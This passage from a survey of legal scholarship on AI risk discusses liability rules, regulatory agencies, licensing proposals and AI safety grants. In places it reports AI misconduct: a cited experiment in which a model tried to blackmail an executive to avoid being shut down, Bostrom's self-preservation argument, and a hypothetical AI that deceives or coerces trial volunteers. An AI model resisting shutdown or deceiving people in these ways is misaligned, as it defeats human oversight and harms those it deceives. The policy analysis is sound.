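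Four questions help to show how seriously each legal writer took that possibility: whether the work mentions superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or a threat to humanity's existence, whether it cites research on the danger, whether it argues about the danger, and whether the danger affects its proposals. The table gives the answers for the main works discussed so far and for a later article by Calo, *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017).

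| Work | Mentions the danger | Cites research on it | Argues about it | Lets it shape the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladeck, 2014 | Briefly | Yes, Bostrom | Hardly | No |
| Calo, 2014 (Brookings) | No | No | No | No |
| Balkin, 2015 | No | No | No | No |
| Scherer, 2016 | Yes | Yes, Bostrom, Russell and others | Yes | Yes, in the statute's purpose and standards |
| Tutt, 2017 | Briefly | Yes, Yudkowsky | Hardly | Only as the top type on a scale |
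| European Parliament, 2017 | In one line | No | No | No |
| Calo, 2017 | Yes | Yes, Bostrom | Yes, as a sceptic | No, he leaves it off the roadmap |

### Vladeck, Balkin and the European Parliament

Calo's white paper for Brookings uses the word "catastrophic" once, about trading algorithms and other software whose behaviour nobody can predict. Balkin uses the word only about securities markets. He lists the *Terminator* films among stories about artificial beings at the end of his essay, and he warns readers not to mistake a vivid imagination for knowledge of the future.

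Part of Balkin's essay concerns control, though of ordinary software. He points out that a hacked system can fail instantly, without obvious signs, and may be unable to recover until a person intervenes. He also suggests that people may come to depend on the machines that serve them, which would make them harder to give up.

Vladeck came closer to the subject. He built his essay around HAL, the murderous computer, and cited several works by Bostrom, including *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). That paper argues that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself, since it cannot achieve the goal once people switch it off. Vladeck wrote in a footnote that there was already "emerging evidence" of intelligent machines learning to break rules to preserve themselves. But he cited only Bostrom's paper, which is a theoretical argument, and two news stories, so he claimed more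 than the evidence of 2014 supported. He put the matter aside, calling the moment when machines overtake human intelligence "purely hypothetical", and his liability rule instead deals with compensating the victims of unexplained car crashes.

The European Parliament removed most of Delvaux's warning about AI from its final resolution. Her draft said that within a few decades AI might surpass human intellect in a way that threatened human control of it, and perhaps human survival. The resolution says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. An annex addresses control on a smaller scale, telling designers to include kill switches and asking engineers to let users undo a robot's last actions.

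### Posner and McGinnis

The robotics scholars could have drawn on two earlier legal writers who took catastrophe seriously. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, examined dangers including asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and particle physics accidents. Robots were a minor topic, but in a passage that Scherer quotes, Posner warned that military robots might "turn on their creators" unless people programmed them carefully.

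Posner's method is more useful here than his remarks about robots. A cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and nobody knows the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Posner therefore suggested also working backwards from the cost of a precaution to the probability that would justify it. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. At that value, a government programme that costs $6 million a year and completely removes one such danger is worthwhile only if the danger has at least a one in 100 million chance of occurring each year. Officials who think the chance is higher should be willing to spend more.

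In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that a ban on AI research would fail because the research was easy to hide and offered military advantages that rival countries would not give up. He proposed that the government instead fund research into AI that would not harm people, through grants like those of the National Institutes of Health.

Scherer thought such funding would not be enough, for two reasons. First, private companies were already spending so much on AI that public money would make little difference unless the government spent on the scale of a world war. Second, companies would still need a reason to use the results. A university might invent a reliable way to stop a runaway delivery robot, but the manufacturer could decide that it cost too much to install.

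The second reason is much stronger. Safety research can be useful without matching the industry's whole budget, because one published method can help every developer. But publishing a method does not make anyone adopt it. Scherer accepted that grants might work alongside tort rules that penalised developers for ignoring the research.

McGinnis's proposal also depended on his claim that institutions "no richer than colleges" were doing AI research. Large companies now build the most capable systems, as Scherer predicted. This would make restrictions easier to enforce than McGinnis expected, but his point about rival countries still applies.

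### Scherer on local and general control

Scherer writes that people might lose control of a machine if a file becomes corrupted, a sensor breaks, a hacker gets in or the machine acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. Scherer is most interested in flawed programming, because the loss of control could then be an unintended result of a deliberate design choice. People might also find it hard to regain control of a machine that could learn and adapt.

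He distinguishes a loss of *local control*, in which the people legally responsible for operating and supervising a system can no longer control it, from a loss of *general control*, in which no human can.

If the delivery firm's robot stops obeying the firm's commands but the manufacturer can still shut it down remotely, the firm has lost local control while people still have general control. The same is true if a thief has taken over the robot, although the thief may be more dangerous than a fault. If nobody can stop the robot, people have lost general control, but perhaps only until its battery runs out. The danger therefore also depends on what a system can do, how long it can keep running and what its objectives are. Scherer makes the last point himself, saying that even a loss of general control need not threaten the public much if the system's objectives match the public's.

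Human values are nearly impossible to define precisely. Scherer illustrates this with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which designers tell a very capable system to minimise human suffering. People find ways to suffer even in good conditions, so the system concludes that it should end the human race as soon as possible.

The system in this example does not hate anyone. Scherer quotes Bostrom's point that an AI could know exactly what people meant and still be indifferent to it. Allowing the system to revise its goals would not necessarily help, because its original programming would set the rules for revising them.

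The textbook example, in which someone types in a single goal to maximise, is now a less realistic description of how the mistake would happen. Developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour by hand, and a model may learn something different from what they intended. This does not make the mistake less likely, because developers can read a written instruction more easily than they can find out what a model has learned.

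Scherer knew the safety literature well. When he discusses the difficulty of defining human values, he cites an essay by Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, a short piece by Russell, and a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies how to make highly capable AI safe. He also thanks Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, and Daniel Dewey, another researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, for commenting on drafts.

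This concern affected his choice of institutions. Citing Bostrom again, he suggested that AI progress might speed up considerably. Courts develop the law slowly and only after someone has been hurt, so he did not expect them to prepare for such a change. He thought that if machines could resist all human control, governments would have to act in advance. He considered a treaty unlikely until countries had their own regulations or strongly agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk.

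Scherer argues that a very capable system must remain under human control, have goals that match the public interest, or both. He includes both requirements in his proposed Act's statement of purpose and in the standards he suggests for certification. This is sensible, because an agency could be wrong about a system's goals and would then need a way to stop it. But the agency would have to certify "goal alignment" even though Scherer explains that nobody can define the values in question, and he leaves its experts to work out how.

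Scherer was careful not to rest his proposal on these extreme cases. He wrote that readers could reject the idea of an existential threat and still accept that fast, autonomous systems would be hard to supervise, as the flash crash had shown. This made the proposal easier to defend, but also explains why the Act relies on liability, which is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

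His idea of local control has since appeared in legislation, though the drafters may not have read him. California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One of the listed causes is a model evading the control of its developer or user, so a developer can comply without believing that AI could escape all human control.

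### Tutt's self-improving algorithms

Tutt cites a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Tutt mostly uses it to support a modest point, that algorithms are hard to predict because they do not think like people. Yudkowsky argues that human brains evolved to understand other humans, so people can often guess what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place. They have no such advantage with a machine, and he writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

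Tutt adds the example of a robot that destroys the light bulbs when someone tells it to darken a room. As in Russell and Norvig's example, the robot follows the literal instruction and ignores what the speaker wanted. Here the result is harmless, because the owner can buy new bulbs and give a better instruction. Tutt does not ask what would happen if the machine were too powerful for its owner to correct.

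In a brief, separate discussion, Tutt writes that many futurists fear someone may develop an algorithm within twenty to forty years that can produce better learning algorithms than itself. It could then improve rapidly until people could no longer understand it. Tutt thinks this is "probably a long way off" and turns to more immediate problems.

Tutt puts self-improving algorithms at the top of his scale but proposes no special rule for them. The agency could presumably refuse to approve one for sale or use, but it might become dangerous while its developer was still building it. To deal with that danger, his proposal would need rules for research and testing, like those in Scherer's Act.

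### Calo's case against the AI apocalypse

Calo dealt with the question in his 2017 primer, under the heading "On the AI Apocalypse". He did not believe that AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future. Machine learning at the time could do narrow tasks impressively, but he saw no clear path from there to a machine that could outthink people in general.

Calo's other argument was that policymakers have limited time and funders have limited money. He feared that if they gave too much of either to a remote disaster, they would neglect the harm that AI was already doing and discourage research on that harm. He accepted that even a distant threat to humanity deserves some thought, but he objected to giving it a disproportionate share.

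The rest of the primer covers the issues Calo wanted people to focus on: fairness in decisions about people, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy, and the loss of jobs. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the real problem with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world. Calo was concerned that officials and companies were trusting machines with decisions that the machines made badly.

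Official opinion in the United States was similar. In September 2016 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of 17 experts, including Calo, found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, and the panel did not expect one soon. It also advised against regulating AI as a whole, because the risks differ so much between fields such as transport and medicine.

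The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* the following month. The report agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that machines with general intelligence like a person's were at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not those fears were justified. It said officials could prepare for distant risks by dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and by funding long-term research. It also recommended that the government monitor progress towards important milestones in AI.

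The White House argument is better than a prediction that superintelligence is far away, because it could hold even if the predicted date were somewhat wrong. But it holds only while the same policies address both present harms and loss of control. Better testing and more technical staff would help with both a biased hiring program and a system that might escape control. A power to halt the training of a very capable model would do nothing about biased hiring, so a government would need to believe in the larger danger before it asked for that power.

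### Research on present harms

Calo was right that legal scholars had found serious problems in systems already in use. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained how a company could discriminate without intending to. An employer that wants software to find good employees must first choose something to measure, such as how long people stay in the job. If women at the company have tended to leave early because their colleagues treated them badly, the software may learn to reject women.

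American law allows people to challenge hiring practices that have unequal effects, but an employer can defend a practice that is related to the job and necessary for the business. Barocas and Selbst feared that a program might pass this test just by accurately predicting what the employer had asked it to predict. Rejected applicants could then lose their case even though the prediction reflected earlier mistreatment.

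Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a technical safeguard in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing a program's source code often does not let outsiders check how the program reached a decision, and may reveal secrets or help people cheat. Under their method, a government office fixes its decision rule in advance and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope. The office can later prove mathematically that this rule produced a particular decision, without revealing the rule. An applicant in the American visa lottery, for instance, could check that officials had not changed the rules after seeing who had applied. The proof would not show that the rule was fair or safe.

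This work has more in common with Scherer's concerns than one might expect from the division between present and future harms. The employer's software and the system that minimises suffering both optimise a measurable substitute for what people want. They differ in the scale of the harm and in whether people can correct it. A rejected applicant can sue, and the employer can stop using the software.

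### Replies to Calo

One reply uses Posner's method, under which a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a good deal of spending. With his figure of $600 trillion for extinction, a one in a million chance each year has an expected cost of $600 million a year. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected cost is only $600,000. The calculation shows that an unlikely danger can deserve attention, but it cannot settle how much. Nobody could show which probability was right, so Calo could accept the method and choose the lower one.

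A stronger reply is that law changes slowly, which worried both Tutt and Scherer. If a legislature waits until a dangerous system is clearly on the way, it may not be able to create an agency, hire experts and write standards in time. This argument supports preparing early, but it does not by itself justify strict limits on research while the danger is still uncertain.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers have a duty to deal with both the present problems of bias and privacy and rarer future harms on the scale of a whole society, much as public health officials treat today's patients while preparing for a pandemic. Companies have little reason to prevent these larger harms because most of the damage falls on other people. The comparison with public health is fair, but health departments also have to divide their budgets, so it doesn't settle Calo's question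 about the proportion of attention each kind of harm should get.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested part of his claim about distraction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. They showed some participants news headlines about AI's threat to humanity. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants overall remained more concerned about the immediate harms.

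Legislators have also worked on both kinds of harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The subjects ranged from deepfakes and biased decisions to "rogue AI systems". Neither finding completely disproves Calo's argument. The surveys measured public worries, not how foundations spend money, and a count of bills cannot show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. But the findings make it harder to claim that concern about one kind of harm must drive out concern about the other.

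### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 changed

The premise about time has changed most. In 2017 Calo could reasonably say that AI systems were narrow. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove difficult theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the leading companies were using such models for part of their own research. AI has also moved beyond some of Tutt's categories. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that GPT-4.5, when told to adopt a particular persona, convinced judges that it was the human in 73% of their five-minute tests. By Tutt's criterion, the Turing test, GPT-4.5 would belong to the type he called "sentient", one step below self-improving algorithms. AI that helps people build better AI does not yet fully match his highest type, which improves itself, but it makes the twenty to forty years he mentioned look too long.

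The AI100 panel's statement about goals also needs qualifying, because companies now sell agents that pursue an objective through many steps, though a person usually supplies the objective. Experiments have also produced the behaviour that Vladeck described too early. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result shows that a model can act to prevent its own replacement, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work.

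The fact that AI systems have become more capable does not prove that people will lose control of them, and no system has yet escaped all human control. Calo argued in 2017 that officials should not neglect people whom AI was already harming. That argument is as strong now as it was then, because it does not depend on how capable the machines are. But he also expected the danger of losing control to stay remote enough for policymakers to leave it off the roadmap, and that expectation has not held up.

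The White House's claim that the same policies would work in either case is also weaker now. An audit for bias in hiring will not show whether a model can copy itself onto another computer or help an attacker shut down a power grid. Testing for those abilities requires different specialists, secure facilities and access to a model before its release, so a government that wants to prevent both kinds of harm now has to pay for separate tests.

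## What the AI safety community took from the legal work

Scherer drew heavily on researchers who feared losing control of AI. Those researchers took much less from the lawyers, although the two groups had met by January 2015 and kept meeting. Conference programmes, grant lists and footnotes each record part of this exchange.

### Drafts, conferences and a podcast

Daniel Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser commented on drafts of Scherer's article. Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Muehlhauser ran MIRI until mid-2015, when he moved to the charity evaluator GiveWell to work on what became Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

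In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. According to the programme in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Calo gave the first overview talk, "AI and the law". On the last morning Vladeck spoke in a session on law and ethics, and Calo sat on its panel with Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. Dewey and Muehlhauser also attended. The organisers promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so we can't tell from the programme who persuaded whom.

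In their questions for the law session, the organisers asked who should be liable when things went wrong and how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers". If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they wrote, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The questions suggest that the organisers were at least as worried about lawsuits holding back a useful technology as about the law failing to restrain a dangerous one. Bostrom, Musk, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, spoke about superintelligence in a separate session.

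Calo also signed the institute's open letter, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015). He thus had more contact with the safety community than most legal scholars, and two years later he argued against giving its main concern much attention in AI policy.

Scherer spoke at the institute's second conference, held in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), he also joined a panel on AI and law with Calo, Walker, the researcher Kate Crawford and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Six years later Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but the shared panel is poor evidence that he took the idea from the lawyers.

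The conference is best known for its 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The principles list how to update legal systems among the questions that deserve research funding. They do not propose a liability rule, a licence or a regulator, although Scherer had already published a scheme with a liability rule and an agency.

That March, Conn (2017) also interviewed Scherer and the philosopher Ryan Jenkins for the institute's podcast, in *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Scherer called AI "largely a blank slate" in law. He explained that legal systems give rights and duties to people on the assumption that people make the decisions, and that this assumption would weaken as machines made more of them. He thought transparency was perhaps the best available guarantee of safety, but that people might understand how the machines worked and still have little control over a society in which machines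 routinely made critical decisions.

Jenkins described an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which had found racial bias in software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Conn asked whether the defendants could sue. Scherer knew of no such case and said nobody had raised the issue with him before. So even among people who worked on AI and law, those who studied bias and those who studied loss of control did not always know each other's subjects.

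### The 2015 grants

At the Puerto Rico conference, Musk promised $10 million for AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals included law in its scope and drew nearly 300 applicants. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in planned grants. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the round's total at $6.5 million.

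These were some of the grants for law and policy:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI policy, shared with Cambridge |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | $116,974 | A study of liability and regulation for autonomous machines |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice University | $69,000 | A summit in Washington on AI and the future of work |

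The institute also funded Heather Roff to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over AI weapons. The four grants in the table make up more than a quarter of the money, so the funders cared about policy, but most of that share went to Bostrom's centre. Wallach's and Asaro's projects were closest to the questions Scherer and Vladeck had asked, and together they received less than 5% of the total. Neither man was a lawyer, although Wallach worked with Gary Marchant, the law professor with whom he had proposed governance coordination committees.

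Asaro, a philosopher of science, technology and media, told a reporter that AI systems would be "largely indifferent to us" but could still do great harm if people designed them badly (Stanford CIS, *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*). He planned to review existing liability law, clarify concepts such as agency and responsibility, and recommend policies in a book. By September 2016 he had published one paper and given a series of talks, according to Kumar's list in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (2016).

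Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains why the law struggles with machines that keep learning after they are sold. He argues that if a machine were only unpredictable, the law could make whoever introduced the unpredictability pay. The problem is harder when the machine also acts without an operator and cannot itself be held responsible. He compares the designer to a parent, who may have to pay for what a small child does but usually not for what the child does after growing up.

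Asaro then sees a drawback in each of the usual remedies. Under joint and several liability, rich manufacturers would expect to pay, so they would try to stop customers from modifying their products, which would hurt amateur and open-source developers. Strict liability already applies to people who keep tigers, and some scholars have suggested treating certain robots as wild animals and others as domesticated ones. But the owner of a learning machine may not know whether it will become dangerous, and might refuse to use it if the possible cost was large and uncertain. Insurers could spread that cost only if they could estimate the risk. Even then, he writes, there may be catastrophic risks that these methods cannot manage.

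He concludes that society needs to rethink what it means by agency and responsibility, and leaves that task for later work. Vladeck had already proposed a specific rule to deal with several of these problems. Scherer's article, which appeared the same spring, had gone further and described a regulatory agency, a testing procedure and a compensation fund.

Wallach's grant paid for a series of workshops at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. He ran them with Marchant, Selman and Stuart Russell to introduce people who were working on similar problems without knowing it. The first workshop, in April 2016, brought together 25 people from universities, the Office of Naval Research, the World Economic Forum and elsewhere (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*). Marchant and Wallach presented a pilot project for governing AI internationally, and nearly everyone agreed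 to work on it.

The second workshop was about whether developers could give machines human values. Wallach thought philosophers and social scientists tended to exaggerate the difficulty, while computer scientists underestimated it.

*Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the project's final report, edited by Wallach, recommends an international congress to find gaps in the oversight of AI and decide how to fill them. It favours technical solutions, standards and codes of conduct, with binding law only where these are insufficient. The project had the larger of the two grants closest to law, but its participants agreed to set aside "explicitly legal concerns", along with unemployment and autonomous weapons, because they thought other groups were giving those subjects more serious attention.

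In a later Future of Life Institute podcast, Wallach said the governance model was very valuable but nobody was taking it up. He had therefore helped arrange the congress, which was due to meet in Prague in April 2020. By then the pandemic had stopped most international travel.

### Law in the 2015 research priorities

The best evidence that the legal work reached AI safety researchers is the document on research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter. Russell wrote it with Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. They thank Calo and Muehlhauser for feedback.

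Russell and colleagues sort their questions into short-term and long-term priorities. Law and ethics come under the short-term heading, with questions such as these:

- What legal framework would best secure the safety benefits of self-driving cars and drones? Here they cite Vladeck.
- Should the existing law of software and the internet cover AI, or does AI need separate treatment? This is the question in Calo's article on cyberlaw, which they cite as a draft.
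- How should governments obtain the expertise they need? They suggest a panel of professionals and academics, and mention Calo's proposed robotics commission.
- How should a self-driving car weigh a small chance of injuring a person against the near-certainty of expensive damage, and should national standards settle this?
- Can autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law, and could anyone enforce a ban on them?
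- How should the right to privacy limit what AI systems may learn from cameras, phone calls and emails?

They also suggest judging any policy by whether it reduces risk, adapts to new circumstances and avoids stifling useful technology, and by whether governments can enforce it and check that people comply. These tests are sensible, but the document does not apply them to any proposal. Calo's commission, for example, would do badly on enforcement because it could not issue orders.

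The long-term part deals with AI that could surpass people at most mental tasks. Its headings are verification, validity, security and control, and it treats all four as technical problems. For example, it discusses how to design a system that does not resist being switched off, but not who should have the legal power to order a developer to switch it off. It briefly mentions law as something programmers might try to teach a machine. Russell and colleagues thought translating a whole body of law into a machine's goals was far beyond the technology of 2015. They also thought the result would work badly, because laws depend on people to interpret them flexibly.

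The document thus treats the lawyers as experts on cars, drones and weapons. That is a fair reading of Vladeck and of Calo's early work, which had little to do with superintelligence. Scherer's article connected law to loss of control, but he first posted it four months after the open letter.

The reference lists of the priorities document and Asaro's paper contain the following numbers of works by the main legal writers:

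| Work | References | Vladeck | Calo | Balkin | Scherer | Tutt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | 85 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asaro, 2016 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the first row mean little, because Balkin, Scherer and Tutt had not yet published when Russell and colleagues first circulated the document. Asaro's list is more surprising, because his subject was liability for autonomous machines and by March 2016 he could have cited Vladeck, Calo, Balkin and a draft by Scherer. He relied instead on an earlier chapter of his own, a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White on the legal status of artificial agents, and articles on treating robots as animals. But his paper is only five pages long, so the omissions don't show that he hadn't read the other work.

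Some safety researchers used legal scholarship that addressed their concerns. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey from late 2014, discusses McGinnis's argument that governments should fund research into safe AI instead of restricting AI research.

When the community later set up its own policy research, it looked more to political science. In 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a research agenda on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute. It covers the likely course of the technology, the politics of competition between states and companies, and the institutions that an ideal system would have. Dafoe also wrote a paper with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn on what any policy for superintelligent AI should try to achieve. A theory of tort law would not have answered these questions, which are broader than liability for a car crash.

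### Licensing proposals from safety researchers

The AI safety community turned seriously to regulation in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and governments were asking what to do. In April the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which recommended, among other measures, certification by outside auditors, national AI agencies and liability for harm that AI causes. These are also the main parts of Scherer's scheme, and he had spoken at the institute's conference six years earlier. But governments already use all of these tools in other industries, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the institute borrowed from him.

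That July, 24 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies published a more detailed plan, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It proposes regulating "frontier" models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples include a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, one that could carry out devastating cyberattacks, and one that could escape human control by deceiving people.

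They argue that such models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and developers may miss them even in testing. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Others may also steal or copy the model, or download it if the developer has released it openly, so a late correction may achieve nothing.

Regulators would act before a model's release by helping to set safety standards and requiring developers to register and report on their work. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities and how well people could control it, let outside experts check the results, and use them to decide whether and how to release the model. They would have to repeat the assessment if they later learned something important. The government could enforce these standards with penalties, or require a licence to release a frontier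 model and perhaps even to develop one.

The largest difference from the earlier legal proposals is that companies might need a licence to develop a model. Neither Tutt's agency nor Scherer's could easily have stopped a company from training a dangerous model in its own data centre. Vladeck's liability rule applies only after harm has occurred. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate development only where the possible harm is so serious that remedies after the fact would be insufficient.

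Elsewhere, their reasoning is closer to Scherer's. They assume that developing these models will continue to require large resources, which would leave regulators with a manageable number of companies to watch. Like him, they worry that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They propose applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, so that developers could not escape them by moving programmers abroad. They also warn that companies might capture the regulator, that licences might entrench the largest developers, and that governments might abuse their new power.

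They had as much trouble as Scherer with definitions. A regulator needs to know before training whether the rules will apply to a model, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. As a simple starting point, they suggested exempting models trained with fewer than about 10^26 computing operations. A company can calculate in advance how much computing a model will need, and a company that can afford to exceed the threshold can probably afford to comply.

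Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that this threshold becomes less effective as developers find more efficient methods, because the same amount of computing then produces a more capable model. They suggested lowering the threshold over time. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53 both used a fixed threshold of 10^26.

Lawyers took part in this work. The authors included Gillian Hadfield, Noam Kolt, two people from the law firm Akin Gump, and Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer then at OpenAI. They thank the law professors Rebecca Crootof and Noah Feldman for feedback, as well as Muehlhauser, who had commented on Scherer's drafts eight years earlier. The plan soon became a standard reference. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) directs readers to two 2023 overviews of what regulators might require of frontier developers, this paper and an article by Helen Toner and Tim Fist.

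### Legal scholars who started from catastrophe

Some lawyers had begun working directly on catastrophic risk before 2023. Christoph Winter and other legal researchers founded the Legal Priorities Project, which published a research agenda in January 2021 on how law could protect people who will live far in the future. Its subjects included AI, biotechnology and the design of institutions. Calo and Vladeck had asked how existing law would deal with a new machine, whereas the project started from the largest possible harms and looked for ways law could address them. The organisation later narrowed its focus and became the Institute for Law & AI.

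Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) returned to a problem that Vladeck and Scherer had left unsolved, which is that lawsuits work poorly against harms too large for any company to pay for. A bad enough catastrophe would leave no court to award damages. Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong.

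Weil gives the example of an AI system that has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. They can sue for their injuries in the ordinary way. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable or more patient such system might have done far more damage. Weil would let the court add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

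In its simplest form, the calculation is

*D* = *pL* / *q*

where *D* is the punitive award, *p* is the chance that releasing the system causes a catastrophe, *L* is the loss if it does, and *q* is the chance that the release instead leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. The company pays *D* only if the smaller accident happens, so its expected payment is *qD*, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe, *pL*.

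Suppose that releasing the system carries a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If there is a 10% chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, the punitive award should be $1 billion. If the developer could halve the chance of catastrophe by spending $30 million on extra testing, its expected punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so the testing would be worth the money. If the smaller accident caused only $2 million of injuries, ordinary damages would have an expected cost of $200,000 and would give the developer almost no reason to pay for the testing.

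The formula has a precedent in the economics of tort law. In 1998 A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if a wrongdoer escapes liability half the time, courts should double the damages when they do find it liable. Weil extends this reasoning to harms for which nobody could ever collect damages. He also recommends strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, arguing that these are abnormally dangerous activities. Vladeck had rejected that justification for driverless cars.

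American courts could not simply adopt the formula. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and a developer might create a serious risk without being malicious or reckless. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual injury, and in the example they would be 500 times as large. The court would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a tenfold error in *p* would make the award ten times too large or too small.

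The developer must also be able to pay. A company with $50 million could not pay either $1 billion or $10 trillion, so Weil would require developers to carry insurance. An insurer can cover an award of $1 billion more easily than a global catastrophe, which is an advantage over earlier schemes. But the proposal depends on dangerous systems failing in small ways first. If a system behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe, *q* would be close to zero and there would probably be no lawsuit in time.

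*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. For example, an agent working for the police should not read someone's private messages without a warrant that the law requires, even if its superiors insist. Officials who want to act illegally have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would remove that check.

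The proposal would put legal duties directly on AI agents, so it overlaps with the European debate on electronic persons, but its purpose is different. Bertolini wanted to give a robot money so that it could pay a victim. O'Keefe and his co-authors want the agent to have duties whether or not it has property or any rights. Balkin would probably object that machines always mediate between people, and that the law should divide duties among those people. The two views are compatible if the developer and the user remain liable when the agent breaks its duties.

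O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss older legal scholarship, but mainly a different strand from the liability articles. Earlier writers had imagined programmers turning a few statutes into code. Because current models can read statutes written in ordinary language, O'Keefe and his co-authors think developers can ask an agent to follow a wide range of existing laws. Ten years earlier, Russell and colleagues had doubted whether law could be translated into a machine's goals, and the ability of current models to read statutes makes that doubt outdated. The technical problem remains, because a developer that cannot make a model follow instructions reliably cannot make it follow the law reliably either.

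Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein went further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would give highly capable AI systems some rights, including the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They argue that a system people could switch off or alter at will might expect to gain by attacking first, but would have more to lose from a conflict if it could trade with people and keep what it earned. Their aim is to prevent a war, whereas the European Parliament had considered legal personality as a way to pay for accidents. The argument works only if the system cares about what it could earn and couldn't get more by force.

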